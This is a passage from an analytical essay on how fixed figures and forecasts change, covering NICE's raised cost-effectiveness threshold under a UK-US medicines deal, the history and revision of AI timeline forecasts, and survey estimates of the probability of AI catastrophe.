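Although nobody had decided to correct the range, inflation had been moving it towards the York estimate. At 2.5% inflation, £20,000 in 2026 is worth about £12,800 in 2008 prices, almost exactly what Claxton and colleagues had estimated for that year. The bottom of the range was therefore about right, provided that the cost of producing a QALY in the NHS had risen with general prices. The group's later estimates, some of which used data from 2016, don't suggest that it had, and if it hadn't, even £20,000 was too high.

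### The agreement with the United States

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the £64bn pharma deal that could cost more lives than Covid* (2026) traces the change to a text message in early 2025 warning of "a big problem" with American tariffs on medicines. The British and American governments announced an agreement on 1 December 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* (2025) presented the agreement as an exchange in which Britain would pay 25% more for new medicines and the United States would exempt British medicines from tariffs.

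The final text, USTR's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), gives NICE's old and new ranges. It also commits Britain to raising its spending on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income by 2036. The tariff exemption lasts until 19 January 2029 unless both governments extend it. It also depends on the major British drug companies signing and keeping separate agreements with the American government.

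The bottom of the range rose by 25% and the top by 17%, though some accounts, including DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), describe the new range as a 25% increase. According to the UK government's *Landmark UK-US pharmaceuticals deal to safeguard medicines access and drive vital investment* (2025), the promised 25% combines the new range with a new set of quality-of-life scores.

The new scores change how many QALYs a medicine gains. If an illness scores 0.6 instead of 0.5, an extra year of life with it counts for 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, but curing it for a year counts for only 0.4 instead of 0.5. This would explain why critics of the deal expect the scores to increase the measured benefit of new medicines, while the ABPI worries about medicines that improve life without extending it. NICE had adopted the new scores by August 2026, when Lamb (2026) set out the ABPI's concern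 in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

Ministers agreed to the new range before they had the power to impose it. In *Prescription Drugs* (2026), an answer to Parliament on 11 March, the health minister Baroness Merron confirmed the increase and acknowledged that the health secretary could not yet direct NICE to make it. The government was still changing the regulations, after a consultation that drew 203 responses. About 40% of the written answers to its first question raised fears of political interference, and 76% of respondents opposed letting NICE skip consultation when ministers direct a change. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports these objections and concludes that none justified changing the plan.

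NICE began using the new range on 31 March 2026, for new appraisals and those already under way. It did not reopen old rejections or change the limits for ultra-rare diseases. If a committee in an appraisal under way had already chosen the highest ratio it would accept for a drug, NICE had planned to add £5,000 to it without further discussion. A limit of £24,000 would become £29,000, whatever the committee's reasons for choosing £24,000. By early April NICE had recommended two cancer medicines under the new range, one for brain tumours and one for a rare stomach cancer.

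### Why the number moved

The cut-off rose by £5,000 because of bargaining. The best available estimates of what the NHS gives up were below the old range, which was evidence against an increase. Inflation was a reason to raise the cut-off, and the government pointed out that it had not changed in over two decades, but no inflation calculation gives an increase of £5,000.

The health department was fairly open about this. It wrote that ministers should set the cut-off by considering matters "wider than health economics", such as trade and investment, and called it a question of public policy. How much to spend on health is a question of public policy, but ministers can't decide how much health the NHS loses when it pays more for drugs from a given budget. NICE told its committees to keep considering this loss, "albeit at a higher value", although nobody had found that displaced care had become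 less productive.

Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) warn in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that such changes leave the analysis uninformative. A committee can still calculate a drug's cost-effectiveness ratio to the nearest pound, but it can't learn whether the drug will improve health overall by comparing that ratio with a figure from a trade negotiation.

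The deal may still have been worth making. A tariff could have reduced jobs and investment. In April 2026 the drug company AstraZeneca announced £300 million of investment in Britain, which its chief executive attributed to the new pricing. Outsiders cannot easily judge the deal because the government has refused to publish its detailed impact assessment. The Nuffield Trust reports in *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement* that the government told it publication would harm Britain's economic interests and trade relationships.

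Without that assessment, the most prominent estimate comes from the deal's critics. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (2026), Cross, Claxton and Hill calculate that the deal will cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by 2036 and cause about 229,000 deaths if the government provides no extra money. That is about £195,000 per death, but elsewhere they use £153,000, which would give more than 290,000 deaths. They also give no value to the health that the additional medicines would bring.

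The 2026 commentary applies the article's method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which it presents as absurd. But pay rises can also displace care, so the comparison doesn't refute the method. The commentary's better points are that the article leaves out health benefits and that medicines become much cheaper once their patents expire.

### What a fixed cut-off was worth

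A fixed cut-off lets a company estimate the highest acceptable price for a drug years before the drug is ready. For the drug in the example, a limit of £30,000 per QALY allows an extra cost of £24,000 per patient, and a limit of £35,000 allows £28,000. The health department acknowledged that a range "fixed for many years" had given companies a stable environment, and that the new ministerial power might make Britain less predictable. It did not estimate the value of that stability in pounds.

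Companies still faced some uncertainty under the old range, because they also pay back a percentage of their sales of branded medicines to the government, and the ABPI complained that this rate was unpredictable. The rate was 23% in 2025 and fell to 14.5% for newer medicines under the deal, so a company now keeps 85.5% of its sales of these instead of 77%. At an unchanged price, that alone raises its income from them by 11%, not much less than the increase at the top of NICE's range.

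Because the cut-off is published, every seller knows roughly how much it can charge the NHS. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add only three to five. Cross and colleagues infer that the NHS will mostly pay more for medicines it would have bought anyway. However, the 91% excludes medicines that companies never submit, and they may now submit some of those. On the other hand, a published limit makes it easier for a committee to refuse an expensive drug with a popular campaign behind it, which benefits patients with less visible diseases.

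NICE anticipated in its *Rationale for implementation approach* that some companies would delay their appraisals between the announcement and the change to wait for the higher range. *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?* (2026) reports that the share of appraisals that ended because the manufacturer made no submission was 24.2% in 2025, 26.7% soon after the announcement and 19.2% once the new range applied. The samples are small, but the pattern is consistent with some companies waiting. NICE rejected no drugs after the announcement, but it had paused the borderline cases.

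In November 2026 the ABPI estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Such a count doesn't include patients who lose care because the money went to medicines.

Companies now have a reason to expect further increases. The ABPI's chief executive called the deal "only the first step". The British government has promised a new repayment scheme by 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the tariff exemption expires. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, presents that timetable as a chance to review the cut-off with better evidence. It will also be a good time for companies to ask for another increase.

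## AI timelines: forecasts that stayed a fixed distance away, and forecasts that moved

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as the year by which it has a 50% chance of doing so. Ministers could simply raise NICE's range, but a timeline is an estimate, so one that stays the same for decades needs evidence to support it.

An AI forecast can keep the same date or stay the same distance from the present. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that a "singularity" of runaway progress would come in 2045. In 2024 he still gave both years, although the wait until 2029 had shrunk from 24 years to five. Other forecasters have kept the wait the same. According to Platt's law, a rule credited to the writer Charles Platt, any forecast will put strong AI thirty years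 in the future. The novelist Vernor Vinge mentioned the law in a 1993 speech, and in its abstract he predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years".

### A slope that separates the two

Let *t* be the year in which someone makes a forecast and *F* the year they forecast. Fit a straight line through several such pairs:

$$F=a+bt,\qquad\text{so the wait is}\qquad F-t=a+(b-1)t$$

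A slope *b* of 0 means a fixed date, like Kurzweil's, and a slope of 1 means a fixed distance, as in Platt's law. If *b* is below 0, the forecast date moves earlier. If *b* is above 1, the date recedes faster than time passes.

Well-known forecasts from before 2021 offer a reasonable first test of whether the predicted arrival of human-level AI stays a fixed distance away. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to equal people in 40 years. His 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* records a 2011 conference survey with a median of 2050. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 to 2013 gave 2040, and a larger one by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016 gave 2061. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation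 Open Philanthropy, estimated about 2050.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast year | Wait | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | 2028 | 40 | machines equal people |
| 1993 | Vinge | 2023 | 30 | means to create superhuman intelligence |
| 1998 | Moravec | 2025 (middle of the 2020s) | 27 | cheap hardware equal to a brain |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 2029 | 24 | computer passes for human |
| 2011 | conference survey | 2050 | 39 | human-level AI |
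| 2013 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040 | 27 | AI can do most professions |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 2061 | 45 | AI beats people at every task |
| 2020 | Cotra | 2050 | 30 | AI transforms the economy |

These eight forecasts are still weak evidence for Platt's law, although they fit it closely, with a slope of 1.04 and an average wait of 33 years. With so few points, the 95% range for the slope runs from about 0.4 to 1.7. The forecasts are also hard to compare, because the predicted event differs in almost every row and Vinge gave a latest date where others gave a middle one.

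Even a single row of the table can be hard to fill in. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, took Moravec's 1988 forecast for strong AI to be about 2010. Commenters under the essay replied that 2010 was Moravec's date for a ten-million-dollar supercomputer with enough raw power, and that he expected human equivalence only by 2028. Using 2010 in the table raises the slope to 1.4, which would mean the forecast date was receding.

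### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers a larger sample of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. They suspected that forecasters find this distance convenient because it makes their work sound relevant and the forecast can't fail during their careers.

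They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The paper's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, came from a mistake, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had *justified* a prediction, and Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by profession. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years out, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The cluster remained after the correction, but it was strongest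 among people who had chosen to work on general AI and were presumably more optimistic about it from the start.

Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that predictions already proved wrong had the same spread of predicted waits for AI as the whole collection, and inferred that the newer predictions were probably as bad. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this inference fails because short waits are overrepresented among failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, half the failed predictions would be ten-year ones and only a sixth would be thirty-year ones, even though the mix of predictions never changed. So if the failed predictions have the same spread as the full set, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

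AI Impacts, a research group, then removed duplicates and doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait. A correlation of zero would mean a slope *b* of exactly 1, so this result also fits a fixed distance. But most of the predictions date from the last decade or two of the collection, which makes a trend hard to detect. The six made before 1980 all had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Platt's law seems to describe the period from about 1980 to 2020 better than the early years of the field.

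The predictions are also less independent than their number suggests. Open Philanthropy found in 2016 that about 70% of a similar collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

A constant wait doesn't prove that forecasters were copying one another, however. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then 30 years, because

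$$(1-0.023)^{30}\approx 0.5$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, and that the median wait is 30 years. If a year passes without AI or any news about how hard it is to build, the median wait is still 30 years. An honest forecaster's predicted date would therefore move exactly one year later for each year that passed, which is a slope of 1. AI Impacts makes the same point more generally, and so treats a constant wait as only weak evidence against the forecasters. The assumption that there was no news is suspicious, though, because computers became vastly more powerful between 1988 and 2020, and it would be surprising if none of that had changed anyone's estimate of the yearly chance.

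### What surveys of researchers found

Public predictions about AI come disproportionately from people with something exciting to say, a bias that surveys avoid. AI Impacts found that survey respondents tend to give dates roughly a decade later than similar people do in public statements.

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues changed the question in 2016 and kept the new wording in 2022 and 2023. They asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every *occupation*.

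| Survey | Who answered | 50% year, professions or tasks | 50% year, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people, from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of highly cited authors | 2040 | – |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 2047 | 2116 |

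If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. Yet the researchers' median forecasts put the second event 69 to 104 years after the first. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, a change that made headlines. Changing a few words in the question therefore moved the median at least five times as far as an unusually eventful year in AI did.

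Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* says the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, sometimes asking for the year by which a milestone was 50% likely and sometimes for its probability by 2026 or 2036. Respondents who are given a year and asked for a probability tend to imply later dates. The named year may act as an anchor, though people could also just be bad at converting between dates and probabilities.

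On the tasks question, the slope between 2016 and 2022 is about −0.2, close to that of a fixed date. Researchers predicted roughly 2060 both times, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38. Between 2022 and 2023 the slope is −13. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys, and respondents could see that AI had reached some abilities earlier than expected. The change looks much more like a response to evidence than like anchoring. We can learn almost nothing from the move from 2040 to 2061 between the first two surveys, because both the question and the respondents had changed.

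### How Cotra arrived at 2050

In a 2020 draft report, Cotra tried to replace intuition with a calculation of when someone could afford enough computing to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world to a degree comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The method is known as "biological anchors" because its estimates of the computing required start from biology.

Cotra started from a colleague's review, which suggested that about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. She allowed about ten times as much for an AI.

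Next she needed the training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model, and here she considered several hypotheses. The cheapest was that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. A childhood and youth of about a billion seconds gives

$$10^{15}\times 10^{9}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

OpenAI had already used more than 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, so this hypothesis implied that transformative AI was very close. The hypothesis that required the most computation was that training must repeat the work of evolution, including the computation done by every nervous system since the first ones appeared.

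Cotra put most weight on hypotheses between these extremes, which treated the AI as an ordinary neural network the size of a brain. The training compute is then the operations per second, times the number of training examples, times the length of each example. With roughly 10^13 examples of one second each,

$$10^{16}\times 10^{13}\times 1=10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If the model must act for about three hours before anyone can tell whether it did well, each example takes 10^4 seconds and the total rises to 10^33. Another hypothesis estimated how many parameters the model needs from the size of the human genome.

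Then she estimated how soon companies could meet that requirement. She expected better algorithms to halve the necessary computing every two or three years. Chips would get cheaper, and companies' spending would grow quickly at first, then more slowly once training runs took up a noticeable share of the economy. She combined all these estimates into a probability for each year, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median was 2040 under her aggressive settings and 2090 under her conservative ones.

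Algorithmic progress turned out to be the weakest input to Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares her assumptions with what happened. Her estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She took that rate as an "anchoring point" and slowed it down, because researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow task. She admitted spending less time on this input than on any other. Her figure implied that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, while later estimates put the improvement at 200%.

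Overall, the model and its 2023 successor by Tom Davidson had effective computing growing 3.6-fold a year, whereas the actual figure was 10.7-fold. Because growth compounds, an error like that has a large effect on the date. To cross twelve orders of magnitude takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx 22\ \text{years},\qquad\frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}\approx 12\ \text{years}$$

When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

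Cotra had brought her median forward long before that. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* put it at about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. Her main reason was a change in the target. She had previously imagined an AI that could do most scientific work, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, since such an AI could soon develop the rest. She also gave some weight to benchmarks that models had passed sooner than forecasters expected. The slope between her two medians is −5, meaning that the forecast date moved five years earlier for each year that passed, but part of that shift comes from the easier target.

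### Thirty years again

Cotra's median forecast was thirty years from the date of her report, as Platt's law predicts. Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, published his objections in 2021 as an imaginary dialogue. In it, he wondered what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had made the model's result so precisely match a figure that people already found reasonable.

He also rejected the method itself, arguing that engineers would reach human-level AI by some route that used computing differently from a brain, just as machines use energy differently from animals. He concluded that the brain's computation is almost no help in predicting the date. He pointed out that researchers in 2006 could not have guessed how AI systems would use computing fifteen years later.

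Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought a trend line through past forecasts would not fall especially close to Platt's thirty years and would predict a longer wait. People could also reach different answers with the same model. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had used the analysis to reach 15 years or less. He also asked what was wrong with forecasting "a few decades" for a few decades, since Moravec's dates from 1988 would look impressive if transformative AI arrived around 2040 or 2060.

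Karnofsky's main defence of the model, set out at length in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that it bounds the date more than it pinpoints it. He argued that by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper method. New methods of the kind Yudkowsky expected would therefore make AI arrive earlier than the model's date. Yudkowsky had already objected that this works only if brute force would succeed at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't.

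The bounding argument is good, but Karnofsky didn't fully follow it. If 2050 is a soft upper limit, his median should have been earlier than 2050, but it was around 2060. He said he moved his estimates later because extraordinary claims carry a burden of proof. That may be sensible caution, but it also pulls any estimate towards what people already consider ordinary, which is very close to Yudkowsky's complaint.

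Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Brute force went much further than Yudkowsky expected, and the model's framework, with corrected inputs, gives a date that forecasters in early 2026 found plausible. But Yudkowsky was right that the published median was too late and that one loosely supported input could move it by decades. It is harder to tell whether the customary answer influenced that input. Cotra chose a slow rate of progress where, she wrote, there was "massive room for judgment", and the result matched the customary answer. But someone who didn't know that answer could have made the same choice for the reasons she gave. If she had recorded the input before seeing any output, as physicists do in blind analysis, the question would be easier to settle.

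### Metaculus and *AI 2027*

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can revise a prediction at any time, so its medians show changes that surveys miss. The easier of its two long-running questions asks when a "weakly general" system will pass a few written tests and play a video game. In October 2022 its median was 2028. The harder question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Its median was roughly fifty years away in 2020, but had moved to 2040 by October 2022 and to 2031 by December 2024. On average, the forecast date for the harder question moved about nine years earlier with each year that passed.

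Fitting one line to a long history of forecasts can hide a change in the trend. Here, the predicted dates stayed about thirty years away until about 2020 and then came closer very quickly. Adding Cotra's 2022 median, the 2023 survey and the 2031 figure from Metaculus to the eight earlier forecasts cuts the slope of the line from 1.0 to 0.6, which matches neither period.

The best-documented revisions are those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, and helped to write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's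 timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication in April 2025, that median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

Newspapers nevertheless treated 2027 as a firm prediction. When the group released a new model in December 2025, several compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from the new one and reported a long delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects these errors and lists the two men's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

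Even after the correction, Voss (2026) reported that October, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. His median that January was December 2030, and he had since brought it forward. Voss also cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That question was about methods, so the answers give no date to compare with the other forecasts.

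Kokotajlo's record contains every kind of slope:

| Period | Median at start | Median at end | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to December 2022 | about 2070 | 2027 | −10 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | 0 |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 | December 2030 | +3.5 |
| January to April 2026 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 | −6 |

(Lifland later inferred the 2070 figure from the 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo gave at the time.) Kokotajlo kept the same date for two years, but that need not be anchoring. Looking back on the time since he joined OpenAI in 2022, he wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected, which gave him no reason to change the date.

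The whole group moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August, they used two new forecasting methods, and their dates moved only slightly earlier.

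The next change was much larger. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so capable that a company would prefer to dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%.

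### Evidence or company

Both men recorded why they changed their minds, so readers can check how much of the movement came from evidence. In 2022 Lifland wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and moved his median from 2060 to 2050. In late 2024 AI did better than he expected at research engineering. But he attributes his mid-2024 move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

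Lifland revised his forecast five times from 2021 to April 2025, each time to an earlier date. On average, the forecast date moved about eight years earlier per calendar year (a slope of about −8). If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction about one time in sixteen. This is weak evidence that he was reacting too little to new information, like the small models that Yuan and colleagues tested. Later in 2025 he moved his forecast from 2031 back to 2035, largely because his group found errors in its own model and built a better one. That was a legitimate reason to change a forecast, even though it came from the group's own work rather than from developments in AI.

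The revisions of April 2026 rested mostly on measurements. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forecasters had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but after new results Kokotajlo revised the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut from three years to one the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, because a new model had impressed him. His impression is also evidence, but it is less rigorous, and nobody else could derive the same figure from it.

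The group gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. This isn't necessarily herding, because those researchers' expectations are slight evidence that automated coding is possible by 2029. If nobody inside the companies thought it was, outsiders would have good reason to doubt it. But these researchers may have commercial reasons for optimism, and the group noted that many other researchers had longer timelines.

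Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, make it possible to put a number on deference. Their simplest model starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was twofold and would need to reach about twentyfold for an automated coder. If the excess over 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait is

$$D\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 4.25\,D$$

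Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that *D* was about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher who thought progress was slower. With a *D* of 3.6 months, the automated coder arrives after about 15 months, in late 2027, and with 5 months it arrives after about 21, in spring 2028. Listening to colleagues therefore made his forecast half a year later. It may also have made the forecast more accurate, since employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

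Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on task length, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive because the same person chose the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, which is a partial form of blind analysis, although Lifland had seen the simple model's output before setting his inputs. Birge's value for the speed of light was wrong even though the results behind it were far more independent than these three methods.

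The November revision is stronger for using evidence from outside the group, but it depends heavily on one rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the 80% share was a guess. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the same group had judged that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures lagging furthest behind. Either that contribution jumped in the autumn or at least one of the two estimates was well off.

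Other forecasters are now likely to move towards 2027 as well. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. That was nine days after the group's revision, so such forecasts may not be independent evidence.

A forecast for 2027 has an advantage over one for thirty years ahead because it can fail soon enough for the forecasters to learn from the failure. By the end of 2027, we will know whether leading AI companies still want their human researchers. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so if governments or companies do, a missed date will be little evidence of whether the forecasters were right.

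## The probability of AI catastrophe: repeated figures and experiments on updating

Unlike forecasters who name a year, such as 2027, someone who puts a 10% chance on AI destroying humanity may never find out how good the estimate was. Survival is the more likely outcome whether the chance is 10% or 0.1%, and extinction would leave nobody to compare the two forecasts. Estimates of this probability, often called "p(doom)", therefore depend heavily on who gives them and how the question is asked.

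### One survey and its many versions

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which asked researchers about AI timelines, also asked how AI would affect humanity. AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people and received 738 replies, some of them incomplete, a response rate of 17%. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

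So "experts see a 5% risk" and "about half of experts see a risk of at least 10%" both summarise the same answers, though the second sounds twice as bad. The median itself came close to being 10%, since that only required slightly more than half of respondents, instead of 48%, to give 10% or more. Even if all 738 people answered the question, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{738}}\approx 1.8\ \text{percentage points}$$

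and another sample of the same researchers could easily have produced the higher median.

AI Impacts was the first to shorten the result. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) has the headings "P(extremely bad outcome)=5%" and "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", which leave out the assumption that such machines will exist. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the 5% median correctly but lists it in a table of risk assessments as the view of "738 AI experts". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the AI Impacts result as roughly 40% of respondents seeing more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes". That threshold excludes everyone who answered exactly 10%, presumably a popular choice. None of these versions is badly wrong, but a reader who saw only one would not learn that five in six of the researchers never replied.

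"Extremely bad" also covers more than extinction, so AI Impacts asked some respondents directly about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 149 people who answered gave a median probability of 5%. Another 162 were asked about this happening because humans fail to control AI, and their median was 10%. These medians are incoherent, because the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was noise, or that a more specific story feels more likely.

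A year later, the much larger 2023 survey again found medians of 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one, which makes noise a less convincing explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5% in 2016, but the repeated figure isn't necessarily a sign of anchoring. The surveys did not show respondents an earlier figure, and the distribution of answers changed. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share who put the risk at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median can stay the same despite such a change because it depends only on the middle answer. If people mostly answer in round numbers, it will also stay at 5% until enough of them move to 10%.

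The choice of respondents can matter far more than the year. Researchers asked a slightly modified version of the broad question at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the attendees were not a random sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band.

### What "10%" refers to

In September 2026 these figures reached a much larger audience. In a post that drew over 110 million views, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% for extinction and the 25%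 chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure covers only the next ten years, and Amodei's may include disasters that most people survive.

A 10% figure also appears in *Prioritizing risks from AI*, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the study counts a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

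Axios adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people hear it as something like an aircraft's failure rate. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes giving two numbers to avoid this confusion. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6 and its "plausibility" is 4/6. A single number in between would not show how much of it came from evidence and how much from ignorance.

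### The Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents answer quickly and have little reason to be accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried to fix both problems. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. From June to October, participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

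The institute offered prizes for persuasive written reasons. It couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so for long-range questions it rewarded those who best predicted what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extinction (under 5,000 people left) | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
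| extinction (under 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

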